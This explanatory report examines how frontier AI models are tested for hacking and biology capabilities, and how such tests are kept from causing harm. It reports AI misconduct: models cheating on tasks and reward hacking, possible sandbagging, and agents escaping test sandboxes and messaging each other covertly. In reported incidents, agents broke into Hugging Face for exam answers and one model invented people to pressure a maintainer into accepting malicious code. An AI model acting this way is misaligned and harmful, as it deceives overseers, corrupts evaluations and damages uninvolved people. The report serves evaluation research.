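Here g is the gain in success rate from doubling the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 times the budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so g is about 5.4 percentage points. At the same rate, gaining another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens, or 1.25 billion. A test with a small budget can therefore miss a lot of ability, but the budget needed to find the rest soon becomes very large.

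A fixed token limit also affects some tasks and models more than others. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models make better use of a large budget. On AISI's short hacking tasks, one recent model's time horizon at 80% reliability rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million.

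The token limit affects how fast hacking ability appears to be growing. AISI's estimate that the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months came from tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. The tests with the lower limit missed some of the progress because AISI stopped the models too early.

Token budgets matter less for biology questions. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works. Virology questions don't give the model this kind of feedback. AISI's results don't cover virology directly, but on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that also lack feedback, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains from extra tokens may not extend to all software tasks, and AISI warns that its samples are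 too small to estimate success rates precisely.

Cost is one reason testers keep token limits low. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average, so ten runs of each of its roughly 95 short tasks would cost about $9,500. A government institute can afford that for one model in one setup, but the cost rises with each model or setup it adds.

AISI and Irregular suggest using cost per success to choose a limit. A very low limit makes each success expensive because hardly any runs succeed, while a very high one makes the tester pay for long runs in which the model made a fatal mistake early on. The limit with the lowest cost per success lies between the two. It is a good guide to what an attack would cost, but a model may still solve harder tasks with a higher limit.

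### Questions seen in training

A model that has already seen a question or its answer can score too high. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI said the result might be inflated because the benchmark uses older flaws that could have been in the model's training data. In one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given. It then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control.

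OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a check for contamination that used a new version of the benchmark, built from 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two zero-days during the test. Contamination may therefore explain part of the perfect score, but it doesn't explain the model's lead over its predecessor.

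A flaw that a model remembers can still be useful to an attacker, because many people run outdated software. But remembering a flaw is poor evidence that the model can find new ones, which is the ability OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns.

Memorised answers are harder to avoid in biology than in hacking. Hackers and security researchers publish new flaws all the time, and testers can turn them into tasks. A new biology question needs an expert to write it and others to review it, or a laboratory experiment to supply the answer. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model predicts how changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. Since some results were already public, OpenAI gave the model measurements for about half of the changes, including the well-studied ones, and scored it only on the rest.

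Keeping tasks private is the best protection, but it prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes and other laboratories from repeating the test.

### Shortcuts

A model can also get credit without doing what the test is meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal by an unintended route, through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI doesn't assume that the model means to deceive anyone.

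Every model in AISI's analysis sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tasks. According to The Decoder, the rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others.

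These figures count attempts, many of which fail. They are also minimums, because AISI found the attempts with an AI monitor that may have missed some. For its published results, AISI also has people read the transcripts. It believes no cheating went undetected in those results, but the reviewers could have missed some too.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

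Shortcuts can greatly change a result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 13 hours, meaning it would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. After human reviewers removed the successes that came from shortcuts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness.

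| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task legitimately if no shortcut had been available. Excluding these runs left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considered none of the figures robust, and relied partly on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

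Cheating is a bigger problem in hacking tests because the model has tools and a whole system to explore. Some shortcuts, such as breaking into the testing software, take hacking skill themselves, but they don't show what the tester wanted to know.

Biology tests can leak answers too. In a retired OpenAI test, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some early versions of GPT-6 Astra worked out from the name of a setting that there was only one correct protein. Knowing that, a model could have scored about 20% by guessing, not far below OpenAI's threshold of 30%. The later version that OpenAI scored got 0%, so the leak evidently didn't inflate the final result.

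Testers can prevent some cheating by cutting off the internet, as Irregular does. But real attackers can use the internet, so removing it may lead testers to underestimate the model. Reviewing transcripts avoids this problem but takes time. METR's full set of about 1,000 runs could finish in a day, but in practice the work takes at least one or two weeks because equipment and tasks break and several people have to check the suspicious runs. An outside tester with three days could not do all of that.

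### Faulty tasks

A faulty task often makes the score too low. The answer key may be wrong, a necessary file may be missing, or the marking may depend on a detail that the instructions left out. AISI once set a hacking task that was impossible because of a mistake in the setup. The model kept trying other ways to get the answer until its attempts to reach AISI's own systems set off a security alert.

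The marking program can produce wrong scores even when the task is sound. SEC-bench Pro, a public benchmark, asks models to find flaws in the parts of browsers that run web code. OpenAI found that its marking program couldn't always trace a crash to the right flaw, which limited how high a model could score. OpenAI had an AI agent review the evidence instead. This probably made the marking more accurate, but the score now depends on another model's judgement.

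Other mistakes, like the accidental head start on Zero Energy, make a task too easy. OpenAI caught one in its own browser test. GPT-6 Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so the result overstated what the model had done. OpenAI asked the model to try again on the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

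Hacking tests have more parts that can break, but someone can usually find the fault by examining the system. Errors in biology tests can be harder to notice. In another retired OpenAI test, the model designed DNA sequences that certain proteins should bind strongly. A separate prediction program scored the designs, but nobody made the DNA and tested it. A model could have gained points by learning the program's mistakes, or lost points for a design that would work in a laboratory but that the program rated poorly. OpenAI now prefers tests based on real experiments.

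### Deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could, which makes the score too low. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would do this if good results might stop its release or lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. However, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples, so it may not behave as well in other situations.

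OpenAI later reported that if GPT-6 Astra tried to sandbag in secret, the company probably couldn't catch it reliably. This is not evidence that the model sandbagged on its biology or hacking tests. Sandbagging is probably harder to detect on biology questions, where a deliberately wrong answer looks like ignorance, than in long hacking tasks, where the model leaves a record of what it tried.

### Saturated tests

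A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest achievable mark that their scores no longer show which is better. The scores may be correct, but they understate how much a new model has improved. For example, METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that long. OpenAI has retired two of its older hacking tests. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, warned that tests designed to last for years were lasting only months.

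Biology has the same problem. AISI found that by December 2025 leading models had far surpassed the expert score of 38% on its biology questions. OpenAI thinks that two of its four tests for the High threshold may be saturated or close to it. One is TroubleshootingBench, where GPT-6 Astra's raw score was only 48%. A test can saturate well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that is the case here.

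Harder tests are easier to make in hacking than in biology, because real products provide difficult targets. OpenAI's new Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges, nearly all based on zero-days. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on ten and GPT-5.6 Sol on one, so the test can distinguish the two models and still leaves room for higher scores. In biology, OpenAI had to find unpublished experiments for its new tests.

Scores from a new test also can't be compared directly with past scores. When METR added tasks and changed its testing software, it retested older models so that it could compare them with newer ones. Few outside testers have the time or money to do that for every change. Even at METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

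### Small samples

Even a test with none of these faults can mislead if it has too few tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, but there were only seven of them. Suppose that the challenges are independent and equally hard, and that the model's true chance of solving each one is p. The chance that it fails all seven is (1 − p)^7. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with seven failures, at one-sided 95% confidence, we set that chance to 5%:

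(1 − p)^7 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

A model that could solve 35% of Elite challenges would fail all seven about one time in twenty. The result is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can't solve most Elite challenges, but it doesn't show that the model can't solve any. To lower the limit from 35% to 5%, Irregular would need 59 challenges without a success, and to lower it to 1%, 299.

If all seven challenges depended on the same missing skill, we would learn little more from the seven failures than from one, and for one failure the same calculation gives a limit of 95%. More attempts at the same seven challenges would show more clearly whether the model can solve them, but not how it would do on others of similar difficulty.

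Small samples are a bigger problem for hacking tests than for biology tests, because difficult hacking tasks take months to build. SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions, but a score near 58% still has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, if we treat the questions as a random sample. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of about three points over GPT-6 Astra on this test could therefore be partly luck, though the comparison is somewhat more precise than that margin suggests because both models answered the same questions.

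### High scores and low scores

A high score takes much less judgement to interpret in hacking than in biology. If a model took control of a target and the tester has ruled out shortcuts, the model can do so under those conditions, though people can still disagree about how closely the test resembles a real attack. In biology, a correct answer is only indirect evidence of what someone could do in a laboratory.

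A low score is weak evidence of safety in either field. One verified success shows that something is possible, but a failure may come from the harness, the budget or the task, and an attacker might find a better approach than the tester did.

But OpenAI has to rely on low scores when it decides that a model is below a threshold. It concluded that GPT-6 Astra was not at the Critical level in biology because the model scored below the threshold on all four current tests for that level. Refusals don't seem to explain the result. On the protein-function test, the standard model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, both well below the threshold of 0.60. On a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. The similar scores make the conclusion more convincing, but weak elicitation could still explain why both versions scored low.

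Low scores are more reliable when the test has many tasks, the tester knows the tasks can be solved, and a larger token budget no longer raises the score. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that meets this last condition, so that it can tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. A low score can also go out of date before the model's successor appears, as AISI found with Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower.

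## How tests are kept from causing harm

Testers could avoid some of these errors by copying real attacks more closely. But the most realistic tests would have people try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, or let the model hack a working company that hadn't agreed to it. Testers therefore give up some realism, and they do so differently in biology and hacking because the sources of danger differ.

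A biology test can cause harm mainly by teaching someone dangerous knowledge or skills. A hard question about a dangerous pathogen and its correct answer contain a small piece of the expertise that an attacker lacks, as does a record of a model answering it well. A laboratory trial could teach more, since the participants leave with practical skills. Researchers use the term "information hazard" for true information that could help someone cause harm, and nobody can take such information back once it is published.

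In a hacking test, the model itself can cause harm. It has tools, a goal and often no safeguards, and it may reach computers whose owners never agreed to take part. It may also find a flaw in widely used software, and anyone who obtains the tester's records could exploit that flaw until the maintainers fix it.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from a Washington research institute, attributes this difference to where the work takes place. A whole hacking operation can run on computers, but biology still requires materials and experiments, so a model that answers a virology question can't carry out its own advice. That could change as AI agents gain control of automated laboratories such as AutoDNA. Biology tests would then need the kind of containment that hacking tests need now.

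### Private questions and threat scenarios

The simplest protection in biology is not to publish the test. This keeps hazardous information from the public and also stops models from memorising the answers. SecureBio, for example, published scores on its high-risk agent task without explaining what the task was. The scores show that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor, but readers can't judge how closely the task resembles anything an attacker would need to do.

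Test writers can also leave out the most dangerous material, as SecureBio did with its virology test. More people can then safely write, review and run the questions. But the test measures only knowledge closely related to the dangerous material, so evaluators have to assume that a model that does well on the test would also do well on the material left out.

Threat scenarios are more sensitive than individual questions. A scenario puts the steps of an attack in order and identifies where an attacker would most need help. A developer needs this information but shouldn't publish it. OpenAI compromises by showing its detailed scenarios to selected outsiders. The company gets some expert criticism this way, but it picks the critics, and nobody else can tell whether it left out an important route to harm.

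### Harmless stand-ins

A stand-in is a task that needs some of the same skills as a dangerous one but produces nothing an attacker could use. OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold in biology are stand-ins in which GPT-6 Astra had to predict experimental results.

These tests pose little risk because they are based on low-risk experiments that scientists had already done. In the protein test, a correct answer predicts a measurement the scientists already have and contains no instructions for making anything. Much of the data is unpublished, which does more to prevent models from answering from memory than to protect the public.

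Predicting measurements is only one part of designing something new. The tests don't cover choosing a goal, deciding which experiments to run, or working out why one failed. Some also give the model thousands of earlier measurements to learn from, which someone working on a new threat probably wouldn't have. A high score could therefore exaggerate the danger, while a low score could understate it if the model is more accurate about a dangerous organism than about the harmless system in the test, or better at planning experiments than at predicting measurements.

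Laboratory tests with harmless stand-ins preserve more of the real task than written questions do. The Active Site trial used harmless tasks, so it could measure whether novices kept cells alive without anyone practising on a dangerous virus. Written plans fall between a quiz and a laboratory trial. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. CSIS points out that this is evidence about writing a plan, not about producing a virus. Such a test is also more hazardous to run than a quiz, because the researchers have to keep any good answers secure.

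Biologists can sometimes learn a lot from a harmless organism. In other research that CSIS describes, scientists used specialised AI models to design thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The experiment showed that AI can help design a working virus, and it did so without using a virus that infects people. It doesn't show how well the same approach would work for human viruses. The researchers also needed expert skills, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory work.

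### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Hacking tests caused real damage in 2026. The most serious case happened during OpenAI's own testing, but outside testers also run capable models with their safeguards off.

In July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack. It had reduced the models' refusals and turned off its classifiers. The models worked in an isolated environment and were supposed to reach the outside world only through an internal service for installing software. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get onto the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them.

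OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that there had been warnings for two months.

| Date | What the AI agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training began leaving each other messages through the software service, and some reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test set off a security alert | On-call staff investigated and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
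| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the service crash | OpenAI found the break-in, took the service offline and restricted access to it |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents reached the internet again, through a different flaw | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it |
| 19–21 July | – | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, linked it to Hugging Face and made it public |

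The agents obtained Hugging Face's internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into accounts on other services using login details that other people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened.

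CSIS criticises OpenAI for patching the immediate flaws after the crash and carrying on. OpenAI also removed a shared password and limited what agents could ask the service to do, but the criticism is mostly fair. Agents were back on the internet a day after the tests restarted, and OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. Its incident leaders hadn't realised that the agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered.

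OpenAI shut down and encrypted the prototype, which it had never meant to release. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour. It also tightened its research systems, accepting that this would slow its work. Greenberg reports in *OpenAI Pauses AI Training Following Security Breaches* that the company slowed the training of some models for two weeks while it improved its safety measures.

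OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have flagged what the agents were doing. It had left them off to find out what the models could do without them. Yet a tester can remove the protections that make a model refuse and still have a separate system watch for connections to outside companies. This monitoring needn't affect how well the model attacks the intended target.

### Claude models and a wrongly connected test

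Anthropic's models also reached real companies, because of a simpler mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the environment wrongly and left it connected to the internet.

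Anthropic found three of the cases, which it announced on 30 July, by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. That result is reassuring, but the January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so searching old transcripts can't replace monitoring tests as they run.

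Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for about a month. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company restarted them with a classifier that monitors the model's tool use and blocks attempts to escape or reach the open internet. Anthropic also moved its riskier tests to more isolated networks.

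### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed, and because a real attacker would be online too. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, using seven models, to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

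On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI stopped every run within an hour of discovering the problem. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, and the two worked together to clean up and notify the users the model had contacted.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said some actions had a limited effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the actions affected real people and organisations. The two accounts are compatible if "harm" means lasting damage, but a volunteer who has to fend off an AI agent's fake supporters still loses time to an experiment they didn't agree to join. AISI also admitted that several cases would have ended worse if people had not been alert.

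The test design made the behaviour more likely. Mistakes in some of the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond the intended task. AISI also didn't specifically tell the agent to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought a model with safety training would need telling. But these mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, since the agent sometimes acted this way even when it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI couldn't be certain when the agent knew that its actions were real.

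### AISI's pause and its October changes

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing, after working with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It had made the three changes it promised in August.

AISI said it would now require a justification for giving agents internet access, and would build finer network controls into its test ranges so that agents can reach only what the test requires.

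General security monitoring caught the July incident only after the agent had spent days acting on the internet. AISI promised monitoring designed for the tests, which can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

AISI concluded that test designers should assume a capable model may go beyond its task, and should limit in advance what it could affect. It also promised more checks that the instructions are correct and that the task can be solved as intended. These checks should make tests safer. They should also make scores more accurate, since an impossible task is a poor measure of a model's ability.

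The network controls matter most, because they don't depend on anyone predicting what the model will try. AISI (2026) likewise says in its October follow-up that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Because Zero Energy had no internet access, the mistake in its setup only gave the models an easier start. In the tests that Anthropic's partner built, a mistake exposed real companies.

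The Australian government gave similar advice in *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026. It recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns testers not to rely only on instructions or on the model's own safeguards. Giving the model a clearer rule helped a lot in AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra, but the model still broke it occasionally, which is too often for a tester that runs a model thousands of times against real targets.

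### Reporting new flaws

A model that breaks into real software may leave the tester with a working attack that nobody can yet defend against. Testers usually handle this through coordinated disclosure, which security researchers developed long before AI models could find flaws. They send the details privately to the software's maintainers, allow time for a fix, and publish only afterwards, if at all.

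OpenAI's announcements about Hugging Face are an example of disclosure in stages. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. It had already reported the flaw to the maker, but it didn't name the product. A week later it named the product and said that it had also reported other flaws that its models found during the investigation. Irregular is doing much the same with the zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found.

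Withholding the details of a zero-day until a fix is available protects users, but in the meantime readers can't check the tester's claim. They can't tell whether it is a serious flaw in a normal product or a minor one that works only in an unusual setup. The maintainers have the details needed to judge this, so a statement from them is better evidence than the tester's description alone. Once a fix is available, the tester can publish enough for other experts to judge the result.

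Reporting a flaw doesn't make the software safe. On 6 July, OpenAI told the maker of its software service about a flaw that agents had used. Two days later, agents were exploiting another flaw in the same product. A fix also protects only the people who install it, so testers have a reason to keep some details private for longer.

### What isolation costs

Cutting off a model's internet access can make its score too low, because it may fail only because it lacks a tool that a criminal could easily get. CSIS accepts that safe tests can't copy real settings perfectly, and asks testers to publish this limit alongside the score.

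But open internet access can also make a test less realistic. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to an exam. An attack on a real company's network has no answer key to find, so a model that searches for one is using a skill the test wasn't meant to measure. Isolation removes that shortcut, and for many hacking tests it may make the score more accurate overall.

A sensible compromise is to give the model local copies of the tools and documents it is likely to need. OpenAI's software service had roughly this purpose, but the agents escaped through it. Testers have to decide how strong to make the containment before they know how well the model can break out. An organisation that built its environment for last year's models may be safe for most of a test, then discover the model's new ability only when it loses control of the model. OpenAI concludes that security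 controls must be strong and independent of each other, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all.

Live blocking has a smaller drawback. If the monitor stops a harmless action, the model may fail a task it could have completed. Testers can deal with this by recording every block and reporting how many runs were affected, much as they report refusals.

Isolating a test makes it less informative, especially when the question is how a model behaves rather than what it can do. AISI's test of Mythos 5 used the real internet, which is how AISI learned that the model would deceive a real maintainer. The later Astra test used a simulated internet, which put nobody outside at risk but made the result harder to interpret. I think the safer test is still clearly the right one, because the people whom the more informative test could harm haven't agreed to it, and testers can learn something about real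 behaviour from the records of models already in use.

### What secrecy costs, and the STREAM standard

Secrecy can hide a weak test as well as dangerous details. A company that writes "we can't share the questions for safety reasons" may be right, but readers can't tell whether the questions are too easy.

Some secrecy goes well beyond test questions and answers. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, discuss the White House's decision not to release its framework for evaluating frontier models. A list of unrepaired flaws has to stay private, but it's harder to see why every part of the framework should, since outsiders could use its general rules to judge whether the government is testing the right things.

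McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for what developers should publish about their chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM covers benchmarks, such as question sets, and comes with a three-page template and model examples. It also works as a marking scheme that outsiders can use to grade a system card. (Several of its authors work at SecureBio and METR, which test frontier models themselves.)

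| Part of the report | What STREAM asks the developer to state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Which threat the test concerns, what result would show or rule out a dangerous ability, and an example question with a response |
| Questions and marking | How many questions there are, what type they are, how people or programs marked them, and how the developer checked their quality |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model took the test, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get its best performance |
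| Performance | Typical and best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | Who the human participants were and how they did, or why a human comparison wasn't suitable |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, predictions about future models, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements |

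Most details about a test are safe to publish. The number of questions or the experience of the human participants would be almost useless to an attacker, but a score means very little without them. An example question and a description of the threat are the hardest details to publish safely. A developer could often choose a harmless example, though it might not represent the questions that matter most.

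When a detail really is hazardous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave it out of the published report and give it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which then provides a statement for the report. In SecureBio's high-risk test, for instance, a government biologist could read the task and confirm that it resembles a real obstacle for an attacker, without revealing the task to the public.

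This is a good compromise, but it requires readers to trust the third party instead of the developer. They have little reason to trust its statement if the third party depends on the developer's goodwill, sees only a selection of the material, or has too little time to check it. Few organisations have both the expertise and the security to do the job. The statement would be more useful if it also listed what the third party had and hadn't examined.

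STREAM also measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a poor test that is reported thoroughly could get a good grade. Even so, thorough reporting would make many weaknesses easier to find. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA. Outsiders can't compare its scores with those from the original unless OpenAI documents what it changed, and a change of question format doesn't need to be kept secret.

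## What testers are given and what their findings change

An outside tester's conclusions are worth more if the tester saw the right versions of the model, had enough time and was free to publish unfavourable results. The developer and the tester usually settle these points in a private contract before testing starts. Brundage and colleagues write that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can substantially influence a test's timing, scope and publication.

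### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a tester receives into access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper is based on public reports, so some private arrangements may be better or worse than those it describes.

With black-box access, the tester sends requests to the model and reads its answers. The developer may give the tester much more than a customer gets, including a helpful-only model, versions saved at different points in training, the model's written reasoning, and a way to turn the classifiers off.

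Grey-box access adds a limited view of how the system works. The tester might see how the classifiers responded to each request, or retrain the model on their own data. A little retraining may bring out an ability that the model has but doesn't show when asked.

White-box access lets a tester examine and change a model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside tester getting it for a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits comes from models with downloadable weights.

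Deeper access can also save time. Suppose a tester wants to know the chance p that a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question. With black-box access, they have to ask n times and count, which leaves a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If p is 30% and the tester estimates it by asking ten times, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. With grey-box access, the tester may be able to see the log-probability the model assigned to the right answer. A value of −1.2 gives p = e^(−1.2), or about 30%, from a single request. This works best when the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the probability depends on that reasoning, so the tester still needs repeated runs.

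The second part, information, covers the training data, the way the developer will deploy the model, its internal test results and its safeguards. A tester who knows the developer's results can ask why their own are different. Sometimes the developer offers only an assurance. OpenAI, for example, once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was some help, but METR could not check it.

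Testers are often short of time. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 working days, and if it had taken 20, it would have ended three days after OpenAI released the model.

A long test has a drawback too, because the developer may keep changing the model while the tester works. That happened to SecureBio, which had only six working days with the updated versions.

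The taxonomy has no separate category for computing budget, although a small budget can make a capable model look weak. Outside testers may struggle to match a developer's budget. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for ways past GPT-6 Astra's safeguards used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000. OpenAI's estimate leaves out the models that carried out the attacks.

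### What each access level supports

Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What the tester receives | What the tester can conclude | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including a helpful-only model and control of the classifiers; basic information | Whether there are obvious dangers or weaknesses, but little more than basic assurance if none appear | A minor update or a low-risk model |
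| AL2 | Grey-box access; more detail about the developer's tests and how it will deploy the model | A more reliable estimate of ability, and where the safeguards are weak | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box access; full internal test reports and details of the training data | Probably the most accurate estimate of ability, and whether the developer's reported results hold up | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the test |

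With AL1 access, a tester can verify a dangerous ability but do little to rule one out. AL2 makes a low score more convincing because the tester can retrain the model, which might have revealed a hidden ability. AL3 could also help testers detect deliberate underperformance, since they may find signs of it inside the model that don't appear in its answers.

The levels are clearer about model access than about time. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 testers as having too little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, but also list at least 20 working days as part of AL1. By that standard, SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra was too short even for AL1, the lowest level, though SecureBio had nearly all the model access that AL1 calls for.

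Testers of the same release can also get different levels of access. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the four private organisations that attacked its safeguards a form of grey-box access, which showed them the blocking decisions at different stages. None of them found a way past the safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's internal attackers, who could also read the model's reasoning and the company's safeguard policies, did find new methods, which OpenAI then worked to block. The two groups may have had different budgets and standards for success, so access might not explain the whole difference, but OpenAI says the extra access made weaknesses easier to find.

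UK AISI's study of whether Astra's reasoning could be monitored is a good example of testers limiting their conclusions to what their access supported. AISI had limited time and couldn't finish testing the model as an agent. Up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were also missing in long simulated hacking runs. AISI therefore made no claim about whether monitoring Astra would work overall.

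Developers have reasons to withhold some access. A helpful-only model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and details of a classifier could help an attacker get past it. A tester who works for several labs might also accidentally pass commercial secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, using temporary accounts and making testers sign confidentiality agreements. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for frontier labs, which seems reasonable because labs have already offered most of its parts separately.

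### Payment, methods and publication

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers may face a conflict of interest when they sell services to the companies they evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has responded with a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for independent testing, including access to the model, payment that doesn't depend on the result, and rules for when a tester should step aside because of a conflict.

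SecureBio is a member of the forum and helped write the standard. Its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* explains how SecureBio tries to meet the standard.

| Area of AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | It asks for versions close to the final product and versions without safeguards, and reports if its access was insufficient |
| Conflicts of interest | It sometimes accepts money to cover the cost of a test, but never on terms that depend on the result, and it discloses whether it was paid |
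| Control of the work | It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public report |
| Openness | It publishes its results, the settings it used, the model versions it tested and how long it had them |
| Sensitive information | It removes dangerous details and protected commercial information, and states whether the removals materially affect its conclusions |

SecureBio lets the developer read a report before publication and identify confidential business information for removal, but the developer can't have a result removed for being unfavourable. A company could still claim that a damaging detail about its safeguards is a trade secret. The statement about whether removals affect the conclusions helps, because readers can tell from it when something important is missing.

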